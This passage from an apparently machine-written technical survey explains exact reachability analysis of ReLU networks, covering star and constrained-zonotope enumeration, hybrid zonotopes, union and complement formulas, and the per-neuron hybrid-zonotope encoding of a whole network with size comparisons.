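In the running example, a zonotope without the cut at the first neuron still gives a range of −1 to 1 for the second neuron. Bak and colleagues therefore shrink the zonotope's box of allowed factors after each cut. The cut α ≥ 0 shrinks the box to [0, 1], so −α ranges from −1 to 0, and no LP is needed to show that the second neuron is off.

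Cutting a piece can only narrow a neuron's range, so a neuron that is stable on the piece is stable on both parts. After each cut, the program therefore recomputes the ranges only for neurons that are still unstable.

### A whole layer in one formula

Chung, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Feedforward Neural Network Training via Reachability Analysis*, write down all the pieces of a layer at once. They wanted to keep a network's outputs out of an unsafe set during training. For a layer of n neurons, let u be a list of n zeros and ones, with 1 for on and 0 for off, and let t = 1 − 2u, so that t_i is −1 for a neuron that is on and +1 for one that is off. Their Proposition 1 turns the constrained zonotope ⟨G, c, A, b⟩ into the union, over all 2^n choices of u, of

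$$\left\langle \begin{bmatrix} \mathrm{diag}(u)G & 0\end{bmatrix},\; \mathrm{diag}(u)c,\; \begin{bmatrix} A & 0 \\ \mathrm{diag}(t)G & \mathrm{diag}(d)\end{bmatrix},\; \begin{bmatrix} b \\ -\mathrm{diag}(t)c - d\end{bmatrix}\right\rangle,$$

$$d = \tfrac12\left(|G|\mathbf{1} - \mathrm{diag}(t)c\right),$$

where |G|**1** adds up the absolute values in each row of G. Row i of the new equations is the half-space formula for t_i v_i ≤ 0, which means v_i ≥ 0 for a neuron that is on and v_i ≤ 0 for one that is off. Multiplying by diag(u) sets the coordinates of the off neurons to 0. Each piece gains n generators and n constraints.

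For u = (1, 0) in the running example, both new equations restrict ξ₁ to values from 0 to 1, and the only non-zero generator is (1, 0), so the set is again the horizontal segment.

The proposition needs every entry of d to be at least 0, because the half-space formula fails when d_m is negative. Chung and colleagues do not state this condition. For a neuron whose input runs from 1 to 3, u = 0 gives d = −½, and the formula returns a piece containing the output 0, which the neuron can't produce. The emptiness LP doesn't detect this error, since its minimum is again exactly 1. An exact implementation has to discard every u for which some entry of d is negative.

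The larger problem is the number of candidates. The network that Chung and colleagues trained has two inputs and ten hidden neurons, which gives 1,024 choices of u, but ten lines divide a plane into at most 56 regions. They use an LP to remove empty pieces after each layer, but only after building every piece, and they list the "exponential blowup" among the method's drawbacks. Cutting neuron by neuron avoids most of this because the program never builds the patterns that would follow from an empty part.

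### Carrying the pieces round a control loop

When a network steers a machine, its output affects the next state, which becomes the network's next input. Zhang and Xu study systems of the form

$$x(t+1) = A_d\,x(t) + B_d\,\pi(x(t)),$$

where π is a ReLU network and A_d and B_d are fixed matrices. A Minkowski sum of the two terms would be too large, because both depend on the same state.

Their remedy relies on how the cuts work. Each cut appends a slack factor with a zero generator and leaves the existing factors alone. If the state is c + Gξ, then on piece i the control is c_i + G_i times the same factors ξ followed by some slack factors. The generators of the two terms can therefore simply be added column by column:

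$$\left\langle A_d\begin{bmatrix} G & 0\end{bmatrix} + B_dG_i,\; A_dc + B_dc_i,\; A_i,\; b_i\right\rangle.$$

The union of these sets over all pieces i is the exact set of next states.

For example, suppose x lies between −1 and 1, the network computes −max(x, 0), and the next state is the sum of x and this control. The true next state is min(x, 0), which runs from −1 to 0. The Minkowski sum of [−1, 1] and [−1, 0] is [−2, 1], which is three times as long. In the formula, the generators 1 and −1 cancel on the piece where the ReLU is on, leaving the point 0. On the piece where it is off, the generator is 1 and ξ₁ runs from −1 to 0, which gives [−1, 0].

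Stars preserve the link to the input in the same way, since every piece still uses the coefficients of the original input set. To find the set of all inputs that reach the unsafe region through a given piece, Tran and colleagues add the region's inequalities to the piece's predicate and combine the new predicate with the input set's centre and basis vectors.

At the next time step, each piece needs its own pass through the network. If every pass produced ten pieces, five steps would produce 100,000. Zhang and Xu acknowledge this exponential growth, although five exact steps took only 1.2 seconds on their small two-state example. Checking safety takes one LP for each combination of piece, time step and unsafe set. Zhang and Xu also extend the method to nonlinear systems by replacing the system's equation with a linear one plus an error set, so the result is no longer exact.

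### How many pieces there are

A set is split into at most 2^k pieces by k unstable neurons, since stable neurons never cut it. Tran and colleagues state the worst case for N neurons as 2^N stars, each with up to about N more inequalities than the input set. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the number of unstable neurons over a control loop depends on the size of the initial set, the size of the network and the number of time steps.

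The number of pieces is usually far below the worst case. Bak and colleagues note that each final piece corresponds to one activation pattern of the network. So if the program removes empty pieces, there are as many pieces as activation patterns that occur somewhere in the input set.

The number of inputs limits how many can occur. In the first layer, each neuron switches along a hyperplane, the flat boundary where its input is 0. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, use a classical result by Zaslavsky, which says that n hyperplanes divide a d-dimensional space into at most

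$$\sum_{j=0}^{d}\binom{n}{j}$$

regions. Ten neurons can give 11 regions with one input, 56 with two and 638 with five. With ten or more inputs, all 1,024 patterns can occur.

Within one piece, everything up to the next layer is affine, so the next layer's neurons again cut along hyperplanes. Serra and colleagues observe that the dimension of the piece's image limits how many parts later layers can cut it into, and that neurons that are off can reduce this dimension. If every neuron in a layer is off, the image is a point and no later layer can split it. If exactly one is on, the image is at most a segment, which a layer of n neurons can cut into at most n + 1 parts. In one of their examples, a network with two inputs and three layers of two neurons, their bound allows at most 30 of the 64 activation patterns, and 20 occur.

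Typical networks may produce even fewer pieces than such bounds allow. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) bound the average number of regions in a large enough cube of inputs when the weights and biases are random and some conditions hold. The bound is the cube's volume times (TN)^d/d!, where T is a constant and N ≥ d is the number of neurons, and depth doesn't appear in it.

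They also counted regions on two-dimensional planes through the input space of networks trained to recognize handwritten digits. The count started near N²/2 and changed little during training. Three layers of 20 neurons (N = 60) give about 1,800 regions, compared with roughly 10^18 conceivable activation patterns.

We can learn little from that experiment about an input set that extends in all 784 pixel directions, though. When the number of inputs is at least N, the theorem's limit is 2^N per unit of volume, which is too weak to help. Tran and colleagues ran out of memory analyzing a digit classifier with only 140 neurons once every pixel could vary by more than 0.0058.

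The number of pieces also depends on the size of the set. A small enough set around a typical input lies inside one region and gives one piece. A larger set crosses more boundaries, and doubling the side of a d-dimensional cube multiplies its volume by 2^d. Exact enumeration can therefore work for five sensor readings over a wide range, but for images only when the perturbation is tiny.

### Why later layers repeat the work

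Each piece enters the next layer as a separate input set. The program multiplies the weight matrix by that piece's basis matrix, finds the range of every neuron and makes any necessary cuts. It can't reuse one piece's results for another, because the pieces have different predicates and zeros in different rows. With two inputs and 50 neurons in the first layer, up to 1,276 pieces can enter the second. A second layer of 50 neurons requires up to 1,276 matrix products and 63,800 range checks, even if it makes no cuts.

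The second layer from the first section, which computes min(h₁, h₂) as h₁ − max(h₁ − h₂, 0), is a small example of this. The new neuron's input is α on both segments. On the horizontal segment (α, 0), α is at least 0, so the neuron is on and the output is α − α = 0. On the vertical segment (0, −α), α is at most 0, so the neuron is off and the output is 0. The program computes the layer once for each segment and gets 0 both times. Merging the segments into one convex set first would take one pass instead of two, but it would bring back the triangle and the false output of ½.

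The pieces are independent, so computers can process them in parallel, as Tran and colleagues do. Bak and colleagues follow one piece to the output before returning to the others. The waiting list then holds at most one unfinished half for each cut on the current path, and the search can stop at the first unsafe output.

Yarbrough and colleagues consider neuron-by-neuron evaluation a bottleneck. They find a layer's regions by moving from one region to its neighbours across shared sides. Each region then starts an independent branch in the next layer. They report enumerating the regions of networks over 150 times faster than competing tools.

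These techniques reduce the time per piece but leave the number of pieces unchanged. The list also stores a lot of duplicate information. The two halves of a cut share their parent constraints, and their matrices differ only in the direction of one inequality and in one row, which is zero for one of the halves. The program still copies everything else and carries both versions through the rest of the network.

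## How does a hybrid zonotope store a union of polytopes?

The two halves of a cut have nearly the same matrices, so a program can store the shared parts once and record the difference with a variable that takes only two values. A hybrid zonotope does this for any number of cuts. Bird and colleagues introduced the format in a 2021 preprint, published in *Automatica* in 2023. They were working on hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switches, rather than on neural networks. In one of their examples, the room temperatures in a building drift continuously while thermostats turn heaters on and off. A switch that could be either on or off can split the set of possible temperatures in two, much as an unstable neuron splits a set.

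### Two-valued factors

A hybrid zonotope is a constrained zonotope with extra factors that can only be −1 or 1:

$$Z = \{c + G^c\xi^c + G^b\xi^b : -1 \le \xi^c_j \le 1,\; \xi^b_k \in \{-1, 1\},\; A^c\xi^c + A^b\xi^b = b\}.$$

The shorthand for this set is ⟨G^c, G^b, c, A^c, A^b, b⟩. The continuous factors (the entries of ξ^c) multiply the continuous generators (the columns of G^c), and the binary factors (the entries of ξ^b) multiply the binary generators (the columns of G^b). The size of the set is the triple (n_g, n_b, n_c), the numbers of continuous generators, binary generators and equations. If n_b is 0, the set is an ordinary constrained zonotope.

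Once every binary factor has a fixed value, G^bξ^b and A^bξ^b are constants, and what remains is a constrained zonotope:

$$\langle G^c,\; c + G^b\xi^b,\; A^c,\; b - A^b\xi^b\rangle.$$

Fixing the binary factors of a hybrid zonotope gives a constrained zonotope called a leaf. There are 2^(n_b) ways to fix them, so the hybrid zonotope is a union of at most 2^(n_b) leaves, all with the same G^c and A^c. The term G^bξ^b shifts a leaf's centre, and A^bξ^b changes the right-hand side of its equations. These equations cut a slice from the cube of continuous factors. Changing the right-hand side moves the cut parallel to itself, which can change the slice's shape. If the cut misses the cube, the leaf is empty.

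Bird and colleagues illustrate this with the generators (1.5, 1), (−1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −1) from Scott and colleagues' triangle. They add three binary factors whose generators are twice as long. Without any equations, the result is eight copies of a hexagon in different places. With the equation ξ₁ + ξ₂ + ξ₃ = 1 on the continuous factors only, it is eight copies of a triangle. If the equation requires all six factors to add up to 1, the leaves are no longer alike:

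| Binary factors equal to 1 | Number of leaves | Equation left for the continuous factors | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| three | 1 | ξ₁ + ξ₂ + ξ₃ = −2 | triangle |
| two | 3 | ξ₁ + ξ₂ + ξ₃ = 0 | hexagon |
| one | 3 | ξ₁ + ξ₂ + ξ₃ = 2 | triangle |
| none | 1 | ξ₁ + ξ₂ + ξ₃ = 4 | empty, because the sum is at most 3 |

A set of size (3, 3, 1) therefore describes seven polygons. Bird and colleagues measure efficiency by dividing the number of binary factors by the base-2 logarithm of the number of non-empty leaves, which gives about 1.07 here, where 1 is ideal. They also arrange the leaves in a tree that branches on one binary factor per layer, so that a search for non-empty leaves can skip everything below an empty branch. Converting a hybrid zonotope back into a list of polytopes can still require computation that grows exponentially with n_b, so they recommend the format mainly for computations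 that never need the list.

### The L as one set

The reachable set of the running example, the L, takes four continuous factors and one binary factor:

$$y_1 = \tfrac12(1 + \xi_1), \qquad y_2 = \tfrac12(1 + \xi_2), \qquad \xi_1 + \xi_3 - \xi^b = -1, \qquad \xi_2 + \xi_4 + \xi^b = -1.$$

Without the equations, ξ₁ and ξ₂ would generate the whole unit square. The factors ξ₃ and ξ₄ are slacks with zero generators. The binary factor also has a zero generator, so it affects the set only through the equations.

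- If ξ^b = 1, the equations become ξ₁ + ξ₃ = 0 and ξ₂ + ξ₄ = −2. Any ξ₁ satisfies the equation on the left, with ξ₃ = −ξ₁. The other one has only the solution ξ₂ = ξ₄ = −1. So y₂ = 0 and y₁ runs from 0 to 1, which is the horizontal segment.
- If ξ^b = −1, the equations become ξ₁ + ξ₃ = −2 and ξ₂ + ξ₄ = 0. Now y₁ = 0 and y₂ runs from 0 to 1, which is the vertical segment.

The size is (4, 1, 2). Storing the two segments separately would take only one generator each and no equations, so the hybrid zonotope is not more compact for a set this small. It becomes more compact when several binary factors combine. Ten independent copies of the L, stacked into one vector with 20 entries, form a set with 2^10 = 1,024 pieces, and the hybrid zonotope for that set has size (40, 10, 20).

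### Operations on all the leaves at once

The closed-form operations for constrained zonotopes carry over. Robbins, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid System Planning using a Mixed-Integer ADMM Heuristic and Hybrid Zonotopes*, list them in compact form. Affine maps, Minkowski sums, Cartesian products and generalized intersections all apply the earlier formula once to G^c and A^c and once to G^b and A^b, and treat the centre and b as before. The generalized intersection, which keeps the points z of Z for which Rz lies in Y, becomes

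$$\begin{aligned} Z \cap_R Y = \{z = c_z + G^c_z\xi^c + G^b_z\xi^b :\;\; & A^c_z\xi^c + A^b_z\xi^b = b_z, \\ & A^c_y\gamma^c + A^b_y\gamma^b = b_y, \\ & Rz = c_y + G^c_y\gamma^c + G^b_y\gamma^b\}, \end{aligned}$$

where γ^c and γ^b are the continuous and binary factors of Y. The new set lists the factors of Z first and those of Y, which have zero generators, after them.

The proofs only match up the factors of individual points, which works the same way for continuous and binary factors. Let the second set have size (n_g′, n_b′, n_c′), and let Y lie in k dimensions. The operations then add the following to the size of Z.

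| Operation | Extra continuous generators | Extra binary generators | Extra equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine map | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minkowski sum, Cartesian product | n_g′ | n_b′ | n_c′ |
| Generalized intersection | n_g′ | n_b′ | n_c′ + k |
| Half-space intersection | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When two hybrid zonotopes are combined by Minkowski sum, their sizes add and their numbers of leaves multiply. For example, the Minkowski sum of the L with itself has size (8, 2, 4) and four leaves. Adding the horizontal segment to itself gives the segment from the origin to (2, 0), and adding the vertical segment to itself gives the segment from the origin to (0, 2). The two mixed sums both give the unit square, so one of the four leaves is a duplicate.

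An intersection can produce empty leaves. To keep the points of the L whose first coordinate lies between ¼ and ¾, take R = [1 0] and let Y be the interval with centre ½ and generator ¼. The new equation is ½ξ₁ − ¼γ = 0, where γ is the factor of Y, so ξ₁ must lie between −½ and ½. This keeps the part of the horizontal segment from ¼ to ¾. On the vertical segment ξ₁ is −1, so that leaf is empty. The result has size (5, 1, 3), although one generator and no equations would be enough to describe the remaining segment.

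Intersecting a hybrid zonotope with a half-space adds one equation and one slack factor for the whole set, however many leaves it has. The formula is the same as for constrained zonotopes, except that d_m also includes the absolute values |hᵀg| of the binary generators. An affine map multiplies G^c and G^b by the weight matrix once, whereas star enumeration repeats that product for every piece.

### Unions

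Bird and colleagues give a formula for joining two separate sets, which intersections and affine maps can't do. Bird and Jain first published it in a separate letter in 2021. The formula keeps the generators and equations of both sets and adds one binary factor ξ^u that selects one of the sets. When ξ^u = 1, extra equations hold every continuous factor of the second set at 0 and every binary factor at −1, so only the first set's factors can vary. When ξ^u = −1, the extra equations hold the first set's factors fixed instead.

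The centre has to change with the switch ξ^u. For two sets without binary factors, the union's centre is the midpoint (c_z + c_w)/2 and the generator of ξ^u is (c_z − c_w)/2. Their sum is c_z, the centre when ξ^u = 1, and their difference is c_w, the centre when ξ^u = −1. The right-hand sides of the equations change in the same way. When ξ^u = −1, A_zξ = b_z becomes A_zξ = 0, which the frozen factors satisfy.

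Holding a continuous factor at 0 takes two inequalities, because 0 lies in the middle of the factor's range. The formula therefore adds two slack factors and two equations for every factor of either set. Factors with a zero generator never move the point, so they don't need to be held at 0, and skipping them keeps repeated unions smaller. For the two segments of the L, the formula gives size (6, 1, 4), compared with (4, 1, 2) for the version built by hand.

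The hand-built version is smaller because it holds an unused factor at −1, the end of its range, where one inequality is enough. Robbins and colleagues, who plan routes for small autonomous vehicles, use the same idea in general. They let each continuous factor α run from 0 to 1 and each binary factor be 0 or 1, and ξ = 2α − 1 converts back. For a union of N sets, each set gets a binary factor λ_i, and the equation λ₁ + … + λ_N = 1 selects exactly one set. One way to freeze the others is to require α ≤ λ_i for every factor α of set i. This is the union from *Sharp Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025). Applied to the L, it reads

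$$y = (\alpha_1, \alpha_2), \qquad \alpha_1 + s_1 = \lambda_1, \qquad \alpha_2 + s_2 = \lambda_2, \qquad \lambda_1 + \lambda_2 = 1,$$

where s₁ and s₂ are slack factors between 0 and 1. The size is (4, 2, 3). Replacing λ₂ by 1 − λ₁ removes one binary factor and one equation, and rescaling the factors to run from −1 to 1 gives exactly the hand-built equations.

Robbins and colleagues shorten this with a condensed union, which needs only one inequality per set. The sum of set i's factors must be at most λ_i times the number of its factors. They give no proof, but checking the two cases is easy. If λ_i = 0, the sum is at most 0, so every factor is 0. If λ_i = 1, the inequality always holds. The condensed union usually has a looser convex relaxation, which is the larger set obtained by letting binary factors take values in between. Another formula, for zonotopes that share generators, such as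 the cells of a grid, stores each distinct generator only once. For two zonotopes with 20 generators each, the sizes are as follows.

| Union formula | Size (n_g, n_b, n_c) |
|---|---|
| Bird and Jain's switch | (120, 1, 80) |
| One inequality per factor | (80, 2, 41) |
| One inequality per set (condensed) | (42, 2, 3) |
| Common generators, if all 20 are the same | (40, 2, 21) |

Bird and colleagues prove that a set is a hybrid zonotope if and only if it is a union of finitely many constrained zonotopes. Each choice of values for the binary factors of a hybrid zonotope gives a constrained zonotope, and the hybrid zonotope is the union of these. Conversely, joining finitely many constrained zonotopes one at a time gives a hybrid zonotope, because the union of two hybrid zonotopes is also one. Since every polytope is a constrained zonotope, any finite union of polytopes is a hybrid zonotope,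 including the exact reachable set of any ReLU network on a polytope of inputs.

The theorem doesn't guarantee a short description, though. Joining N pieces with the switch takes N − 1 binary factors, and the formulas of Robbins and colleagues take N. Listing the 1,024 pieces of the ten stacked L's and then joining them would take at least 1,023 binary factors, compared with ten for the Cartesian product. So to describe a network compactly, a method has to build the description from the neurons rather than from a list of pieces.

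Hybrid zonotopes with different matrices can contain the same points. The L has descriptions of sizes (n_g, n_b, n_c) = (4, 1, 2), (6, 1, 4) and (4, 2, 3). The interval [−1, 1] can be written as a single continuous factor ξ^c, or as ½ξ^c + ½ξ^b, whose two leaves are [−1, 0] and [0, 1]. The size is therefore a property of the description, not of the set.

### Complements

Hybrid zonotopes are bounded, so Bird and Jain compute a set's complement only within a bounded region, and they include the boundary of the original set. They use the complement of a group of obstacles as the region in which a simulated system may move. Complements also make it possible to check with a MILP whether one set lies inside another, because a set lies in the interior of Z exactly when it doesn't intersect the complement of Z.

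The complement is far more complex to represent than the union. For example, the complement of [−1, 1] within [−3, 3] consists of [−3, −1] and [1, 3]. The interval [−1, 1] stretched by a factor 1 + δ contains x when |x| ≤ 1 + δ, and x is outside the original interval if the smallest δ that works is positive. The equations must pick out this smallest δ, which means that either x = 1 + δ or −x = 1 + δ. If they only required that some δ between 0 and 2 works, the description would include the inside of the interval, because δ = 0 works for x = 0.

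For a general constrained zonotope, finding the smallest δ is an LP. Bird and Jain write the conditions that identify an LP's optimal solution (the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions) directly into the equations of the hybrid zonotope. Most of these conditions are linear, but each factor has an upper and a lower bound, and for each bound there is an either/or condition that takes a binary factor. A constrained zonotope in n dimensions with n_g generators and n_c equations therefore has a complement of size

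$$(9n_g + n_c + n + 1,\; 2n_g,\; 7n_g + n_c + 1).$$

The triangle has size (3, 0, 1), and its complement has size (31, 6, 23). For the interval, the formula gives size (11, 2, 8), although 2ξ^b + ξ^c describes the same two pieces with size (1, 1, 0).

If the set is a hybrid zonotope with many leaves, computing its complement takes even more work. The optimality conditions identify the smallest δ only for a convex set, so the formula applies to one leaf at a time. A point is outside the union only if it is outside every leaf, so Bird and Jain intersect the complements of all the non-empty leaves. For a set with 1,000 non-empty leaves, a program must first find those leaves and then compute 1,000 complements. Computing a union requires neither step, because it operates directly on the matrices.

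### Shared factors

A Minkowski sum gives each set its own factors, so it includes unreachable points when both sets depend on the same quantity, as in Zhang and Xu's control loops. Suppose y is a point of the L and a later layer computes y + y. The true result is the L at twice its size, but the Minkowski sum of the L with itself also contains the unit square, because it adds points of the horizontal segment to points of the vertical one.

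The matrices of two sets don't show whether the sets share factors, so a program has to track this. *Reachability Analysis of ARMAX Models* (2023) gives each generator of a zonotope a number. Generators with the same number share a factor, and only independent generators get a new number. *Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2024) uses two kinds of addition, the Minkowski sum and an exact sum that keeps the dependence between the sets.

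Another way is to stack a point and its image in one vector. Because this is just an affine map, it adds no factors and no equations:

$$\{(z, Rz + s) : z \in Z\} = \left\langle \begin{bmatrix} G^c \\ RG^c\end{bmatrix}, \begin{bmatrix} G^b \\ RG^b\end{bmatrix}, \begin{bmatrix} c \\ Rc + s\end{bmatrix}, A^c, A^b, b\right\rangle.$$

In the running example, the input is x = y₁ − y₂, an affine function of the output. Adding x as a first coordinate to each point of the L gives the points (y₁ − y₂, y₁, y₂), which form the graph of the network. The first two continuous generators become (½, ½, 0) and (−½, 0, ½), the centre becomes (0, ½, ½), and the size is still (4, 1, 2).

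The graph gives the output for any input. For x = −½, a generalized intersection with R = [1 0 0] adds the equation ξ₁ − ξ₂ = −1. If ξ^b = 1, then ξ₂ = −1, which would require the impossible value ξ₁ = −2. If ξ^b = −1, then ξ₁ = −1 and ξ₂ = 0, which gives the correct output (0, ½). The Cartesian product of the interval [−1, 1] and the L has the same sets of inputs and outputs, but x has its own factor, so fixing x at −½ would leave the entire L as possible outputs.

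The input is rarely an affine function of the output, so most graphs need a union. Glunt and Pangborn (2026), in *Moving Horizon Estimation of Hybrid Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, treat systems that follow a different affine rule in each region of their states. They stack each region with its image under the rule that applies there and then join the results:

$$\Psi = \bigcup_i \left( \begin{bmatrix} I \\ M_i \end{bmatrix} D_i + \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ f_i \end{bmatrix} \right),$$

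where D_i is a region and x ↦ M_i x + f_i is its rule. They use such graphs to estimate a system's recent states from noisy measurements. To find out which rule was active at each step, they also stack a list of zeros and a single one that marks the rule. For the L, it is enough to stack the binary factor itself as a third coordinate, which is 1 on the horizontal segment and −1 on the vertical one.

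## How is a whole ReLU network written as one hybrid zonotope?

A 2023 method builds a ReLU network's hybrid zonotope from its neurons, with one binary factor per neuron. An earlier construction, from 2022, was exact but could grow exponentially.

### Cutting and rejoining

The earlier construction, from Zhang and Xu's *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (2022), starts with a hybrid zonotope of inputs and cuts it at every unstable neuron, as star enumeration does. It finds the neurons' ranges with MILPs instead of LPs. After each cut, it joins the two halves again with Bird and Jain's switch, so it doesn't keep a list of sets.

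Every step is exact, so the result is the exact reachable set, and the next layer has only one set to process. In a later version of the paper, Zhang and Xu state as a separate result that a hybrid zonotope can therefore represent a ReLU network exactly.

The union makes the number of binary factors grow exponentially with the number of unstable neurons, because Bird and Jain's formula keeps all the factors of both sets, and here both sets are copies of the same parent. If the parent has n_b binary factors, each half also has n_b, and the union has 2n_b + 1, where the extra factor is a switch that selects one of the halves. Starting from none, the count goes 1, 3, 7 and reaches 2^N − 1 after N unstable neurons. Most of these factors are redundant. After two neurons, the set contains two copies of the factor that indicates whether the first neuron is on, and the switch always fixes the value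 of one of them.

The number of continuous factors grows faster. Each cut adds one slack factor. The union keeps the factors of both halves, and fixing those of the unused half takes two more slack factors for every continuous or binary factor in either half, so one neuron turns n_g into 6(n_g + 1) + 4n_b. Zhang and Xu give a worst-case growth of order 4^N − 1, but the recursion, which matches their column-tracking algorithm, grows roughly like 6^N. For one input and N unstable neurons, the sizes compare with those of the 2023 construction as follows.

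| N | Cut and rejoin | One graph per neuron (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (12, 1, 10) | (5, 1, 3) |
| 2 | (82, 3, 78) | (9, 2, 6) |
| 3 | (510, 7, 502) | (13, 3, 9) |
| 10 | about 145 million continuous generators and as many equations, 1,023 binary | (41, 10, 30) |

These numbers assume that the program never simplifies the set along the way. Even so, a list of the 1,024 possible pieces for ten neurons would take far less memory than 145 million generators.

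### The graph of one neuron

In the spring of 2023, two groups removed the copying by representing the graph of the ReLU instead of the image of the incoming set. Cutting and rejoining computes the image, which contains only the neuron outputs and depends on the incoming set, so the program has to rebuild the set at every neuron. The graph, the set of pairs (v, max(v, 0)), is the same bent line for every incoming set, so a program can store one bent line per neuron and then require each neuron's input to agree with the previous layer. This requirement is an intersection, which lists the factors of each set only once.

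Ortiz and colleagues prove that the ReLU graph over the interval from −a to a is a hybrid zonotope of size (4, 1, 2). They use three copies of a parallelogram with generators (a/2, a/2) and (a/2, 0). The middle copy is centred at (0, a/2), with corners at (−a, 0), (0, 0), (a, a) and (0, a). The copy centred at (−a, −a/2) meets it along the segment from (−a, 0) to the origin, where the neuron is off. The copy centred at (a, a/2) meets it along the segment from the origin to (a, a), where the neuron is on. The graph is therefore the intersection of the middle copy with the union of the other two.

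That union is cheap because its two members differ only in their centres. A single binary generator (a, a/2) moves the centre from one to the other, with no equations at all. Intersecting with the middle copy then gives

$$\Phi = \left\langle \begin{bmatrix} \frac a2 & \frac a2 & 0 & 0 \\ \frac a2 & 0 & 0 & 0\end{bmatrix}, \begin{bmatrix}0\\0\end{bmatrix}, \begin{bmatrix}0\\ \frac a2\end{bmatrix}, \begin{bmatrix}\frac a2 & \frac a2 & -\frac a2 & -\frac a2\\ \frac a2 & 0 & -\frac a2 & 0\end{bmatrix}, \begin{bmatrix}-a\\-\frac a2\end{bmatrix}, \begin{bmatrix}0\\-\frac a2\end{bmatrix}\right\rangle.$$

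In words, v = (a/2)(ξ₁ + ξ₂) and h = (a/2)(1 + ξ₁). Dividing the two equations by a/2 and subtracting the lower one from the upper one leaves

$$\xi_1 - \xi_3 = \xi^b - 1, \qquad \xi_2 - \xi_4 = \xi^b + 1.$$

- If ξ^b = 1, then ξ₁ = ξ₃ is free, and ξ₂ − ξ₄ = 2 forces ξ₂ = 1 and ξ₄ = −1. So v = h = (a/2)(1 + ξ₁), which runs from 0 to a. The neuron is on.
- If ξ^b = −1, then ξ₁ − ξ₃ = −2 forces ξ₁ = −1 and ξ₃ = 1, while ξ₂ = ξ₄ is free. So h = 0 and v = (a/2)(ξ₂ − 1), which runs from −a to 0. The neuron is off.

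This is the L from the running example in different coordinates. If (y₁, y₂) is a point of the L, then (a(y₁ − y₂), ay₁) is a point of the graph, and flipping the signs of ξ₂ and ξ₃ turns these two equations into the equations of the L.

The other group arrived at the same size by another route. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, write down the two segments of the graph directly, over an interval from −α to β, and join them with Bird and Jain's switch. They then remove two redundant continuous generators, which leaves

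$$v = \tfrac{\beta}{2}(1 - \xi_2) - \tfrac{\alpha}{2}(\xi_1 + \xi^b), \qquad h = \tfrac{\beta}{2}(1 - \xi_2), \qquad \xi_1 + \xi_3 + \xi^b = 1, \qquad \xi_2 + \xi_4 - \xi^b = 1.$$

Here ξ^b = 1 means off and ξ^b = −1 means on, the reverse of Ortiz and colleagues' convention, so reading activation patterns from the binary factors requires knowing which version produced them. The two ends of the interval can also differ, which matters for the choice of bounds. Both papers present the step as an improvement on the 2022 construction, and the published version by Zhang and colleagues cites Ortiz and colleagues' lemma as a similar formulation.

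### From neurons to a network

Suppose layer ℓ has n_ℓ neurons, and let Φ^(n_ℓ) be the Cartesian product of n_ℓ copies of the graph, with the coordinates reordered so that all the inputs v come before all the outputs h. Chung and Kousik (2025), in *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis*, write the whole construction compactly. With X as the set of network inputs and the weights named as before, it reads

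$$Y_0 = X \times \Phi^{n_1} \times \dots \times \Phi^{n_L},$$

$$Y_\ell = \{\text{points of } Y_{\ell-1} \text{ with } v^\ell = W^\ell h^{\ell-1} + w^\ell\}, \qquad \ell = 1, \dots, L,$$

$$F = \{(x,\; W^{L+1}h^L + w^{L+1}) : (x, v^1, h^1, \dots, v^L, h^L) \in Y_L\}.$$

Every pair (v, h) in Y₀ satisfies h = ReLU(v), but the layers are unconnected until the second line links each one to the next. The last line is an affine map that keeps the input x and computes the output, so F is the graph of the network. Dropping x from F gives the reachable set.

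Y_L represents the network exactly on X if every neuron's input stays between −a and a. At any point of Y_L, each layer's v follows from the previous layer's h through the network's weights, and each h is the ReLU of its v, so the point consists of the values the network computes on x. Conversely, if the bound holds, the values computed on any x in X form a point of Y_L.

A link is an equation between coordinates, so it adds one equation and no slack factor. For neuron i with factors ξ_{i1} and ξ_{i2}, fed by neurons j of the previous layer, it reads

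$$\tfrac a2(\xi_{i1} + \xi_{i2}) - \tfrac a2\sum_j W_{ij}\,\xi_{j1} = w_i + \tfrac a2\sum_j W_{ij}.$$

Each weight between two hidden layers thus appears in a single entry of A^c.

The size follows by addition. Every neuron brings four continuous generators, one binary generator and two equations from its graph, plus one equation from its link. If X is a box in n dimensions, it brings n generators. A network with N neurons therefore has a graph of size

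$$(n + 4N,\; N,\; 3N).$$

Theorem 1 of Ortiz and colleagues gives 4N continuous generators, omitting the n that appears in both their examples and the count in *zonoLAB*, the toolbox that implements the construction.

| Layer widths | Task | N | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 20, 10, 10, 1 | approximate cos x₁ + sin x₂ for x₁ and x₂ between −5 and 5 | 40 | (162, 40, 120) |
| 2, 8, 4, 1 | imitate a controller for a two-state system | 12 | (50, 12, 36) |
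| 784, 5, 5, 1 | tell handwritten 1s from 7s | 10 | (824, 10, 30) |

The n generators are necessary because the neurons' factors don't determine the input. In the last network, the first layer reduces 784 pixels to five numbers, which aren't enough to recover the pixels.

Zhang and colleagues build the same set one layer at a time. At each layer, they map the current set through the weights, restrict the v coordinates of the layer's product of graphs to the mapped set by intersection, and keep only the h coordinates. After the last layer, they stack the input's generators, padded with zeros, on top of the output's. The size is again n_g + 4N, n_b + N and n_c + 3N for an input set of size (n_g, n_b, n_c).

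The side on which to pad with zeros depends on the order of the factors. Zhang and colleagues put the zeros on the right, which is correct if the input set's factors come first. The generalized intersection formula given earlier puts the incoming set's factors last, so the zeros belong on the left. Programs may use other formulas, such as the one in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, which gives an equivalent set. Padding on the wrong side would attach the input to the wrong factors and make the graph wrong, though the output set on its own would still look right.

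### The running example

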